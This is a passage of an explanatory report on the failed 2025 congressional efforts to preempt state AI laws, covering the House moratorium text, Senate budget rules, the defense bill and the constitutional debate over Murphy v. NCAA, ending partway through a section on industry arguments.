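# The failed 2025 attempts in Congress to block state AI laws, and how they led to Trump's December executive order

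## State AI laws in 2025 and the ways Congress can override them

In 2025 Republican leaders in the US Congress, backed by the White House, tried twice to stop the states from regulating artificial intelligence (AI). They first put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that summer's budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1. In November they tried to add an override of state laws to the annual defense bill, and gave up within weeks. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order that pursues the same aim, though a president has weaker powers to override state laws than Congress does. Senate rules hindered both attempts in Congress, and those rules are very different for a budget bill and a defense bill.

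### What the states had done by spring 2025

In 2025, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law. Members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nearly half of those were provisions inside spending or defense bills. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed that spring, is narrow. It makes it illegal to knowingly publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gives social media platforms 48 hours to take them down. It has no clause overriding state law, as Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) notes.

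The states had done far more. Their legislatures had taken up 1,009 AI bills in the 2025 sessions by mid-May, according to *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* (2025) by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Sixty-one had already become law, compared with 99 in all of 2024. Other counts from the same year are much lower. The National Conference of State Legislatures (2025), which represents state legislatures in Washington, D.C., counted about 550 bills in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers 210 bills in 42 states because it includes only those that would affect how private companies develop or use AI.

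The gap comes mostly from different definitions of an AI law. MultiState's total includes laws on study committees, driverless cars, facial recognition and funding for AI education. The narrower counts are a better guide for companies concerned about compliance. States had enacted 136 AI laws in 2025 by late November, and MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) classifies only 26 of them as imposing duties on private developers or on businesses that use AI. Sixty-five of the 136 dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video.

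Four states' laws come up most often in the debate over federal override:

- Colorado's AI Act, signed in 2024, covers AI systems that help make important decisions about people, for instance in hiring, housing or health care. Developers must document these systems, assess them for bias and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.
- California's AI Transparency Act, also from 2024, requires watermarks in AI-generated output and free tools for detecting it, as Inside Privacy's *State Legislatures Consider New Wave of 2025 AI Legislation* describes. A second transparency law, SB 53, followed later in 2025 and requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks.
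- Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 requires some licensed professionals, such as mental health providers, to disclose when a consumer is dealing with AI. Others, such as telemarketers, must disclose it if the consumer asks.
- Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's voice and likeness against unauthorized imitation, including imitation by AI.

Colorado's law, the outlier, was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but in August 2025 state legislators could not agree on amendments and postponed it to June 30, 2026. Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on extreme risks from the largest models, in 2024. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) concluded that a clash of state rules on AI development was plausible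 but had not yet happened.

### Three ways to override a state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law on the same matter, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, or courts can infer preemption where federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for state rules, or where a state law conflicts with a federal one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption*, courts presume that federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose" of Congress. Because there was no broad federal AI statute from which courts could infer preemption, anyone who wanted to displace state AI laws wholesale in 2025 needed Congress to pass new legislation.

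Congress can override state laws in several ways. The most familiar is to set a federal rule and bar states from having their own. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a statute that banned such state laws and set a much weaker federal labeling standard. Congress can also allow exceptions. When it overrode state rules on vehicle pollution in 1967, it let only California apply for a waiver.

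Under a federal minimum, or "floor", states must meet the federal standard but may go beyond it. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which overrides weaker state pollution standards but leaves stricter ones in place. State legislators wanted a floor for AI too. In *Testimony on Behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*, Tabin (2025) asked Congress for a "strong baseline" of protections to which states could add.

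A moratorium leaves state laws on the books but bars states from enforcing them for a fixed period. The version Congress considered in 2025 set no federal rules in their place. If Congress instead replaced Colorado's AI Act, a company selling hiring software there would follow a federal rule rather than the state's. If Congress set a federal minimum, the company would follow the federal rule and any additional Colorado requirements. Under a moratorium like the 2025 version, it would face neither a federal AI rule nor enforcement of Colorado's act, but generally applicable laws, such as those against discrimination, would still apply.

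Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement, and that writing the federal rule often helps settle which state powers to remove. They also cite a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field; it must also create a federal scheme that regulates the private parties involved. A moratorium would therefore have faced constitutional as well as political challenges.

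### Budget reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and in 2025 the Republicans held 53 seats. Technology companies had already spent years seeking a federal privacy law that would override state ones but, according to MultiState, could not get 60 votes for it.

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The House and Senate first adopt a budget resolution, which instructs particular committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by set amounts. The committees draft the changes, and the budget committees combine them into one bill. The law limits Senate debate on that bill to 20 hours, so no 60-vote motion is needed to end it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) lists 24 such bills enacted since 1980, including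 the major tax laws of 2001, 2003, 2017 and 2025.

A reconciliation bill has to be about the budget. The Senate adopted the Byrd rule in the mid-1980s, after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia complained that one reconciliation bill contained 122 extraneous items. A provision that fails any of the rule's six tests is open to challenge. Two of the tests matter most here. The first requires a provision to change federal spending or revenue, or the "terms and conditions" on which the government spends or collects money. The second requires that the provision's budget effect not be "merely incidental" to its policy effect.

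The second test compares a provision's effect on the budget with its effect on policy, so even a provision involving a very large sum can fail. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) gives the example of the 2015 attempt to repeal the requirement that Americans hold health insurance. Repealing it along with a similar mandate on employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years. The Senate parliamentarian, the nonpartisan official who advises on the chamber's rules, still advised that the savings were incidental to a policy that affected 270 million people. Republicans then kept the requirement but cut the tax penalty for ignoring it to zero. The parliamentarian accepted that version, though some argued that it amounted to the same policy. A measure that fails as a direct change to legal requirements can thus survive as a change to taxes or funding,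 and in June 2025 senators redrafted the AI moratorium with that approach.

The Byrd rule is enforced only when a senator objects to a specific passage. If the presiding officer agrees, that passage is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. The parliamentarian usually reviews the text with Senate staff beforehand, a process nicknamed the "Byrd bath", and drafters rewrite passages that seem likely to be struck. The rule does not apply in the House, so a provision can pass there before facing the test in the Senate.

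Senators can still remove a provision that the parliamentarian has allowed. The 20-hour limit applies to debate but not to amendments, so senators can keep proposing changes after the time runs out, usually with two minutes of explanation shared between the sides before each vote. This stage, known as the "vote-a-rama", often runs without a break until nobody has any more amendments to offer. An amendment to delete a provision ordinarily needs only a simple majority, so a handful of Republicans voting with the Democrats would be enough to remove the AI moratorium.

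### BEAD

Senators tied the moratorium to money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, the largest federal investment in broadband so far. Congress created it in 2021 with $42.45 billion for the 50 states, the District of Columbia and the territories to bring fast internet service to places without it. Allocations range from $27.1 million for the US Virgin Islands to $3.3 billion for Texas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, announced in December 2024 that it had obligated the whole sum, meaning it had legally committed the money to the states. (To deobligate money is to withdraw that commitment.) But a state needed approval for a final spending plan before building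 could start, and in June 2025 the agency changed the program's rules and cancelled the final approvals it had already given. As late as August 2025, no BEAD money had gone to construction projects. States were counting on billions of dollars they had not yet received, which gave Congress strong leverage over them.

### The defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy for the military and authorizes its spending, though other bills provide the money. By the end of 2024, Congress had passed one for 64 fiscal years in a row. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives this record as part of the reason lawmakers often use the bill to carry legislation from committees unrelated to defense. A proposal that would never get floor time alone can be included in the bill, and members who dislike it must then decide whether to vote against the whole bill because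 of it. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, arguably the most expansive federal AI law up to 2025, also passed as one division of a defense bill.

The Byrd rule does not apply to the annual defense bill, so a ban on state AI laws would not have to pass as a budget measure. But the bill still needs 60 votes to advance in the Senate. In December 2024 the Senate voted 83 to 12 to end debate on that year's bill, with members of both parties in favor, The Washington Times (2024) reported. When one party withholds its votes, the bill stalls. This happened in July 2026, when Democrats objected to the war with Iran and a motion to take up the bill got 50 votes to 46, ten short of the number needed, according to Legis1. An AI provision that drove away most Democrats could endanger the whole defense bill, so the bill's managers had good reason to keep such a provision out.

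### Events from May to December 2025

- May 13: The House Energy and Commerce Committee approves a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, section 43201(c) of the budget bill (the "House ban").
- May 22: The House passes the budget bill by a single vote, as PYMNTS reported.
- June 5: Senate Republicans publish a version by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas that makes a ten-year moratorium a condition of BEAD money (the "Senate pause"), which Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, set beside the House text.
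- June 29: Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Cruz agree on a five-year pause with conditional exemptions (the "Blackburn-Cruz text").
- July 1: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.
- July 4: The budget bill becomes law without it.
- September: Cruz publishes an AI policy framework and introduces its first bill, the SANDBOX Act, listed in BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025).
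- November 17: News reports say that House Republican leaders are considering the defense bill as a vehicle for preemption.
- November 18: Trump calls for "one Federal Standard" on AI, a demand that the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) places at the start of the renewed push.
- November 20: Republicans begin a last-minute effort to insert preemption into the defense bill, by the account of Bullock (2025).
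- Early December: Congressional leaders leave preemption out of the defense bill.
- December 11: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 (the "December order").
- December 17: The Senate passes the defense bill by 77 votes to 20, a tally published by the Senate Republican Leader (2025).

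## What the House ban said and what it would have stopped

The House ban took up about two pages of a budget bill more than a thousand pages long. Lawyers and advocates disagreed about which state laws it would block, largely because of how its drafters joined the exceptions together. They also disagreed about whether the ban was constitutional.

### From the committee text to the House vote

Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the first version of the ban on May 11, 2025. The committee's *Committee Print* (2025) puts the ban in subsection (c) of section 43201, which otherwise deals with government computer systems. Subsection (a) gives the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal information technology with commercial AI, subsection (b) lists what the money can be used for, and subsection (d) defines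 the terms.

The drafters had a procedural reason to put the ban alongside the Commerce Department's money. On its own, the ban would have had no obvious effect on the federal budget, making it an easy target under the Byrd rule. In *Policy analysis*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan inferred from the layout that the likely defense was that the department would struggle to modernize its systems if differing state laws slowed the spread of commercial AI. Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued along similar lines in committee. The connection is weak because all three permitted uses of the money concern systems inside the Commerce Department, and neither the money nor the ban depends on the other. In the version the House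 passed, the money would have expired in September 2034, while a ten-year ban enacted in mid-2025 would have lasted until mid-2035.

The committee took up the text on May 13 and voted early the next morning. Democrats tried to delete the ban and failed, and the committee advanced it 29 to 24, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. Obernolte told the committee that Congress should write its own AI rules and that "no one wants this to go on for ten years." But nothing in the text would have ended the ban early if Congress wrote those rules.

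On May 16 the House Budget Committee voted the whole bill down, and Republican leaders revived it within days. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, then tried to strike the ban in the Rules Committee, the bill's last stop before the floor, and lost. The text that reached the floor, in the U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, differed from the May 11 version in three main ways:

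- The May 11 text covered state laws "regulating" AI. The new one covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce".
- A new exemption let states keep enforcing any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty.
- The definition of an AI system no longer included the words "software" and "application".

The interstate commerce wording and the criminal exemption came from talks with consumer protection groups, according to an Energy and Commerce Committee spokesperson, who said the changes mattered for enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material (IAPP, *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*). The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, largely along party lines (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*).

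Less than two weeks later, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, one of the 215 who had voted for the bill, said she had not known about the ban. She called it a violation of states' rights and wrote that she "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there". If every other vote had stayed the same, her switch would have defeated the bill, though leaders could perhaps have kept her vote by dropping the clause. The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025) names only Greene as having missed the AI ban. Representative Mike Flood of Nebraska voiced similar regret about a different clause, which limited judges' power to hold people in contempt. Greene suspected that others had missed the ban too. FOX 13 News' *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* quotes a post in which she wrote that none of her colleagues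 had "said a single word about this clause until I went public".

The ban had been public for eleven days when House leaders finished the final version of the bill at 10:40 p.m. on the evening before the vote. A committee had debated the ban, and Representative Brendan Boyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said he had raised it in the debate. Members had only about eight hours to read the bill's 1,037 pages, but only the late changes to the ban were new that night, and those mostly narrowed it.

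### The prohibition and the definitions

For ten years after its enactment, the House ban would have barred any state, city or county from trying to "enforce" a law it covered. States could still have passed AI laws, but the staff of Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought they would have little reason to. The ban covered "any law or regulation", including those already on the books. By contrast, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who had proposed an AI moratorium in 2024, described the idea in May 2025 as applying to new state laws.

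The ban does not define two of its key verbs. "Enforce" plainly covers a state attorney general suing a company, but it is less clear whether it covers a state court awarding damages in a private lawsuit. The drafters probably meant to include private suits, since the exceptions name "civil liability" among the burdens a state may not place on AI.

The other undefined verb is "regulating". In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide for R Street, Frazier and Thierer (2025) asked whether the ban would reach only laws aimed directly at AI or also general laws that happen to affect it. They expected courts to lean toward the narrower meaning because of the presumption against displacing the states' traditional powers. They also acknowledged a debate over whether that presumption applies when a statute expressly preempts state law, as the ban would have.

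There was sharper disagreement over the phrase "entered into interstate commerce". In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Iskandar Haykel (2025) rated 16 enacted state laws by how likely the ban was to void them. Haykel thought the phrase would probably spare a New Hampshire law that forbids state agencies to use AI to manipulate, discriminate against or surveil the public, because the law does not appear to regulate AI in connection with interstate commerce. Cantwell's staff listed the same law among those the ban would block. They thought a state could still govern AI it built itself, but not commercial AI it bought. Cantwell's staff seem to have the better reading for purchased software, since a product sold across the country has entered interstate commerce in any ordinary sense.

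The ban's definitions made it broader than its popular name, the AI moratorium, suggests. It covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. It used a 2020 federal statute's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. It defined an AI model as a software component that uses AI to turn inputs into outputs, and an AI system as any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs on AI "in whole or in part". Removing "software" and "application" from that list probably changed little, because most software is also a tool or a utility.

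The ban's definition of an automated decision system also covers systems that don't use AI. It includes any "computational process" derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output, such as a score, meant to materially influence or replace a human decision. A decades-old statistical formula for calculating credit scores would fit. Haykel thought the definitions might even reach social media laws, such as New York's 2024 restrictions on addictive feeds for minors, but doubted that the ban's drafters intended this.

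### The exceptions

The text calls its exceptions a "rule of construction", meaning an instruction to courts on how to read the ban. They have four parts:

- **Laws that help AI.** The law's "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI or make it easier to deploy, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement in a way that encourages its adoption. Frazier and Thierer give the example of a law that makes it easier to test AI in a particular sector.
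- **General requirements.** The law places no substantive requirement on AI, for instance on design, data handling, documentation or civil liability. It may do so only if federal law imposes the requirement, or if a generally applicable law imposes it in the same manner on other systems with comparable functions.
- **Fees.** The law charges no fee and demands no bond, unless the charge is reasonable, reflects costs and treats AI like comparable systems.
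- **Criminal penalties.** States may enforce any provision "to the extent that" breaking it carries a criminal penalty.

In the House-passed text, an "or" separates the exemption for laws with criminal penalties from the other three conditions, which are joined by "and." Read literally, a state law without criminal penalties would be exempt only if its main purpose was to promote AI, it imposed no AI-specific requirement and it charged no improper fee. An ordinary consumer fraud statute fails the first condition because it was not passed to promote AI. It would survive only if a court decided that it did not "regulate" AI.

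Supporters read the exceptions differently. Frazier and Thierer treat any one condition as enough to save a law, and Zweifel-Keegan read the May 11 version similarly. At a House hearing the day before the floor vote, Obernolte rejected the claim that states could no longer use their fraud and deception laws against AI, saying "the states will be free to do that" if those laws did not single out AI.

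Taken to its logical conclusion, this reading fails too, because a law that charges no fee automatically meets the fee condition. If that were enough, a state could outlaw AI entirely and enforce the law as long as it charged no fee, and the ban would stop almost nothing. A court would probably have looked for a compromise, such as requiring a law to pass both the general-requirements test and the fee test, whatever its purpose. That fits what Obernolte said about the ban's aim, but it does not fit the grammar very well, because the drafters wrote "or" elsewhere in the same passage when they meant to offer alternatives.

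The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* says the scope of the House version is disputed but concludes that it would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law regulating AI. It lists an exception for generally applicable laws among those that lawmakers added later in the fight over the clause. This suggests that the institute did not think the House wording fully exempted such laws.

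Even on the reading that favors the states, the exception for general laws has a practical problem. It depends on whether a state treats AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions, but the category of automated decision systems already includes most software that scores or ranks people, so few systems remain outside the ban for comparison. Frazier and Thierer suggest that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending should strengthen its discrimination law for all automated decision-making systems used in lending, rather than single out AI. But automated decision systems are one of the three technologies named in the ban, so such a law could still have been unenforceable.

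### Four state laws under the House ban

The House ban would have blocked Colorado's AI Act on any plausible reading. The act covers high-risk AI systems, which companies sell across state lines. It aims to prevent discrimination and places its duties on AI specifically, so the exception for general requirements would not have applied. Haykel lists it among the laws the ban would "likely" void, and Cantwell's staff and Zweifel-Keegan also name it. It would also fall under Frazier and Thierer's principle that the ban would void laws singling out AI. Ordinary discrimination law would still have applied, but Colorado could not have enforced the duties meant to catch bias beforehand. A ban enacted that summer would have blocked the act before it took effect.

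**The right to opt out of profiling.** Many state privacy laws let people refuse to have their personal data used for profiling, which usually means automated processing that evaluates or predicts things such as a person's health, finances or behavior. Cantwell's staff counted 17 states with such a right, including Texas, Tennessee and Indiana. They expected the ban to block the parts of these privacy laws that apply to AI but leave the laws as a whole in place. Zweifel-Keegan reached much the same conclusion, assuming courts could separate those parts from the rest.

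Frazier and Thierer gave a more reassuring reading for R Street, writing that broad privacy laws would generally remain in force because they apply to any company that handles personal data, whatever technology it uses. They conceded that the ban could block an AI-specific rule inside such a law, such as a product impact assessment required only of companies that use AI models. Their disagreement with Cantwell is therefore about whether a profiling opt-out is specific to AI.

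The Texas law shows why this is hard to settle. Its opt-out looks technology-neutral because it applies to "solely automated processing" used for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which covers far more than AI. But a process that profiles people for such decisions also looks like an automated decision system, which the House ban covered whether or not it used AI. Haykel rated it "possible" that the ban would block the Texas law. Haykel wrote that a court might spare the law because it regulates AI only incidentally, but that this would conflict with the plain meaning of the text. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, thought one of the exceptions could reasonably be read as saving state privacy law, but told The Markup that nobody could count on courts to agree (*Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations*, 2025). The opt-out was probably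 in more danger than R Street's guide suggests, because the guide mostly covers laws that target AI and barely covers the wider category of automated decisions.

Washington State lets people sue when someone discloses, or threatens to disclose, a fabricated intimate image that identifies them. Cantwell's staff wrote that the ban would override state laws that let victims of AI-generated sexual images sue, but that Washington's law might survive as "content-neutral".

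Their first statement is stronger than the text supports. The House ban covered laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, whereas a victim who sues over an image seeks damages from the person who posted it. Haykel draws this distinction between a technology and its output when discussing a Wisconsin law on political ads. A state law that covers any fake image, including one made by hand in a photo editor, has an even stronger case for surviving the ban because it does not single out AI. A claim that applies only to AI-generated images is more vulnerable, and so is a duty placed on whoever supplies the image generator. On this example, R Street's general approach is more convincing than Cantwell's summary. Tennessee's ELVIS Act raised a similar question, which became central to the Senate negotiations in June.

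A 2025 Virginia law makes it a crime to use synthetic content, including deepfakes, for fraud or defamation, and also allows the people depicted to sue. Under every reading of the House-passed text, the words "to the extent that" in the criminal exemption would have let prosecutors keep using the criminal part. The civil part would have needed other grounds to survive, and Haykel thought the ban might void it. The May 11 text had no criminal exemption, so under that version even the criminal part would have depended on the argument about technology and output. Frazier and Thierer's list of exceptions omits the criminal exemption, although they updated their guide on June 3, after the House had added it.

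The exemption also left states a way around the ban. The text did not specify how serious a criminal penalty had to be or what kind of conduct it had to punish. On its face, a state could have kept an AI disclosure rule by making a violation a minor offense. The ban was meant to lighten the burden on AI companies, but the exemption would have given states a reason to prosecute conduct they would otherwise have handled with fines or lawsuits.

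### Murphy v. NCAA and the constitutional dispute

Under the Supreme Court's anti-commandeering doctrine, based on the Tenth Amendment, Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order state governments to pass laws or refrain from passing them. In Murphy v. NCAA (2018), the leading recent case, the Court struck down a federal statute that barred states from authorizing sports gambling because it was a direct command to the states. The Court explained that a federal law can preempt conflicting state law only if it imposes restrictions or confers rights on private parties.

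Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) sets out the critics' case. The House ban addresses only states and their subdivisions. It sets no rules for AI companies, and no federal framework governs private AI development. A counterexample is the Airline Deregulation Act, which forbids states to enforce laws on airline prices, routes or services, and which the Court accepted as valid in Murphy. Just Security answers that the airline law was part of a comprehensive federal scheme, so the Court could read it as giving airlines a federal right. The article argues that if an order to the states could create such a right merely as a side effect, there would be no difference between preemption and commandeering.

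In *Moratoria After Murphy*, Jared Riggs, then a third-year student at Yale Law School, defends the legality of a moratorium, though he thinks broad preemption with no federal standard would be a bad idea. On the wording, he relies on the Court's warning in *Murphy* against being "confused by the way in which a preemption provision is phrased." The airline statute also begins with a prohibition on states.

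Riggs then asks whether Congress must regulate an industry before it can preempt state laws on it. He finds no Supreme Court case that struck down an express preemption clause because the federal rules behind it were too thin. Congress can create rights without a regulatory scheme, as it did in 1866 when it gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts. Even where Congress has passed nothing on a subject, courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily, as the Supreme Court did with an Illinois rule on truck mudflaps in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines*. Riggs also argues that adding federal rules for private parties would not make a command to the states constitutional. Congress regulates gun sales heavily, but the Court still ruled in *Printz v. United States* that Congress could not make state officers carry out a federal scheme. The gambling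 statute in *Murphy* also contained some rules for private parties, and the Court still struck it down.

Another objection is specific to moratoriums. Suppose California bans students from using AI to write essays, Congress then blocks new state AI laws, and Montana later passes the same ban. Students in Montana can use AI but students in California can't, so it is hard to name a federal right they share. Riggs replies that the right is to be free from a certain kind of state law, much as airlines have a right to be free from state laws on fares.

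The House ban would have avoided this last problem. Riggs defends a moratorium on new laws, while the House text would have stopped enforcement of both old and new laws, so neither state could have enforced its essay rule during the ten years. In this respect, the House ban was closer to ordinary preemption than Riggs's version.

Riggs's account also holds up fairly well against the worry that preemption and commandeering would become indistinguishable. A right to be free of a state law makes sense when that law burdens someone. But the law that New Jersey's gambling reformers wanted would have permitted gambling, and it is hard to see why anyone would need a federal right against being permitted to gamble. So under Riggs's theory, Murphy could still be decided the same way, while a ban on state rules that burden AI companies would be upheld.

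Riggs's argument is weaker where a state's rules govern its own agencies. If Cantwell's staff read the text correctly, the House ban would have stopped New Hampshire from enforcing limits on its own officials' use of commercial AI. A federal law that forbids a state to enforce limits on itself is much harder to describe as protection for a private party, and much closer to the kind of order that Murphy prohibits. The mudflap case also doesn't fully support his argument. The Court struck down one rule because it burdened interstate trade, whereas the House ban would have set aside a whole class of laws without weighing any of them.

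The interstate commerce wording that the House added does little to settle this, because it ties the ban to a subject Congress can regulate, while the dispute in Murphy was about the means Congress had used. Earlier laws do not settle it either. Frazier and Thierer point out that in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, Congress limited state rules or taxes without putting equivalent federal ones in their place. But the internet tax moratorium was much narrower and at first lasted only three years, and both statutes are about two decades older than Murphy. According to Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, some scholars believe that Murphy would invalidate a tax ban of that kind today.

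Riggs has the stronger case for the ban as applied to laws that regulate private companies, although the text gave courts little support because it never mentioned a right. Better drafting might have removed much of this difficulty. Just Security accepts that Congress could meet the constitutional test by explicitly granting a right to engage in certain activity. Riggs suggests wording that would make people immune from civil liability under state AI laws passed after a given date. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a court should infer a right that Congress did not state.

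Inside Privacy reported that the budget bill became law without the House ban. States therefore kept their enforcement powers, attorneys general had no statute to challenge, and no court had to decide the question. It was still open when Congress took up preemption again in November.

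## Why the White House and the industry wanted a moratorium

Three months before the House ban appeared, Representative Jay Obernolte warned a technology conference that AI regulation was following the same course as data privacy, where states had written competing laws because Congress had never passed a comprehensive one. Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork’ state AI laws* (2025) reported that he wanted Congress to take the lead this time. Obernolte had led the House's AI task force, and Representative Brett Guthrie called him instrumental in drafting the ban, according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025). Guthrie also presented the ban as the solution to a patchwork of state rules, The Markup reported. Most of the other arguments for a moratorium build on this concern about conflicting state laws.

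### The patchwork and its cost

An AI company usually sells the same model in every state. If each state has its own definition of a risky system and its own list of required documents, the company must satisfy all of them at once, build separate versions, or stay out of some states. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8 that it was hard to imagine how the company would "comply with 50 different sets of regulations", as PBS reported. Vague duties make compliance harder. Frazier and Thierer argued in Lawfare that nobody has settled what "reasonable care" means in developing a model, and that trial courts should not have to work it out.

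Companies already faced a patchwork of state privacy laws, so backers of a moratorium had to explain why AI laws would be worse. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, said the privacy laws had become "manageable" because they share concepts and provisions. He doubted that AI laws would become manageable in the same way because states interpret AI so differently, according to IAPP.

Backers mostly cited the number of bills as evidence. Thierer, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, counted more than 1,000 pending measures and warned of "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks". That number is a poor measure of companies' legal obligations, since most bills fail and most of those that pass impose no requirements on private companies. Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at the 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. They found that 22 states had banned AI-generated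 child sexual abuse material or other sexual images made without consent, 17 had restricted AI in political ads or required disclosure, and 16 had set up bodies to study the technology. Only Colorado had put broad duties on developers.

Fu and Phillips-Robins also argue that differences between state laws justify preemption only if the industry forms a national market, in which economies of scale outweigh the benefits of local choice. Developing large models fits that description, because most of the cost comes up front and the product is much the same everywhere. Using AI to evaluate mortgage applications fits it less well, because states have long experience with that kind of regulation. The patchwork argument is therefore strongest for rules on model development, but hardly any state had such rules, and the House ban also covered uses of AI.

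Backers offered very little evidence of what compliance would cost, though their claim that a patchwork of state laws would be expensive is plausible. The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a June press release, collects eleven supporting statements from groups such as the National Association of Manufacturers and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and none includes a cost figure. One reason is that Colorado's act had not taken effect, so any estimate of its cost would have been a forecast.

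### Small firms

Backers said the cost of complying with state AI laws would fall hardest on startups. Reading a law, documenting a system and hiring a lawyer cost a ten-person company nearly as much as they cost a giant, but take up far more of its budget. The American Innovators Network, a lobby group for startups, made this case in *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward*, noting that large companies have hundreds or thousands of lawyers. Richards (2025) argued for the Chamber of Commerce that the patchwork of state laws hurts small businesses disproportionately. The investor Joe Lonsdale went further in *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*, claiming that the largest technology companies were "thrilled" at the idea of a patchwork, presumably because it would hold back their smaller rivals.

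Lonsdale's claim is hard to reconcile with the lobbying. Microsoft and Meta treated the moratorium as their top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a paper for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) accepts that small firms' worries may have some basis but expects large companies to gain at least as much. Alvarez argues that large companies can afford to comply with many state laws but would rather avoid the delay and scrutiny.

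The point about fixed costs is sound, but a moratorium is not the only way to address it. The American Innovators Network wrote that complying with even one state law can keep a startup out of the market. If so, one federal law could do the same, and the problem is regulation itself rather than the number of regulators. Legislators can also exempt small firms, as California did later in 2025 when it limited SB 53 to large developers.

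The network also described a milder measure than the one before Congress. It told senators that the pause would leave laws already in effect alone and restrict only attempts to control the design or training of models. The National Retail Federation, in its statement for the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, supported a pause on "both future and existing" state laws, which was a more accurate description of at least the House text.

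### One state setting rules for the country

A company that cannot easily sell a different model in California may follow California's rules everywhere. California's legislators would then be setting rules for people in Texas who never voted for them. In a one-page summary of the Senate text, Senator Ted Cruz objected to leaving any one state with "the power to set AI rules for the entire country" (MLex, *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill*, 2025). Adam Thierer likewise told Congress that some states are far more aggressive than others and have more influence on national markets. He singled out California, which had almost 50 AI measures pending (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*).

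Cruz's examples were California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed, and Colorado's AI Act. Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the Colorado law "turns AI into the left's DEI police", meaning that it would enforce diversity, equity and inclusion policies. He was objecting to what the law requires, and the objection would apply equally if all 50 states had passed the same act.

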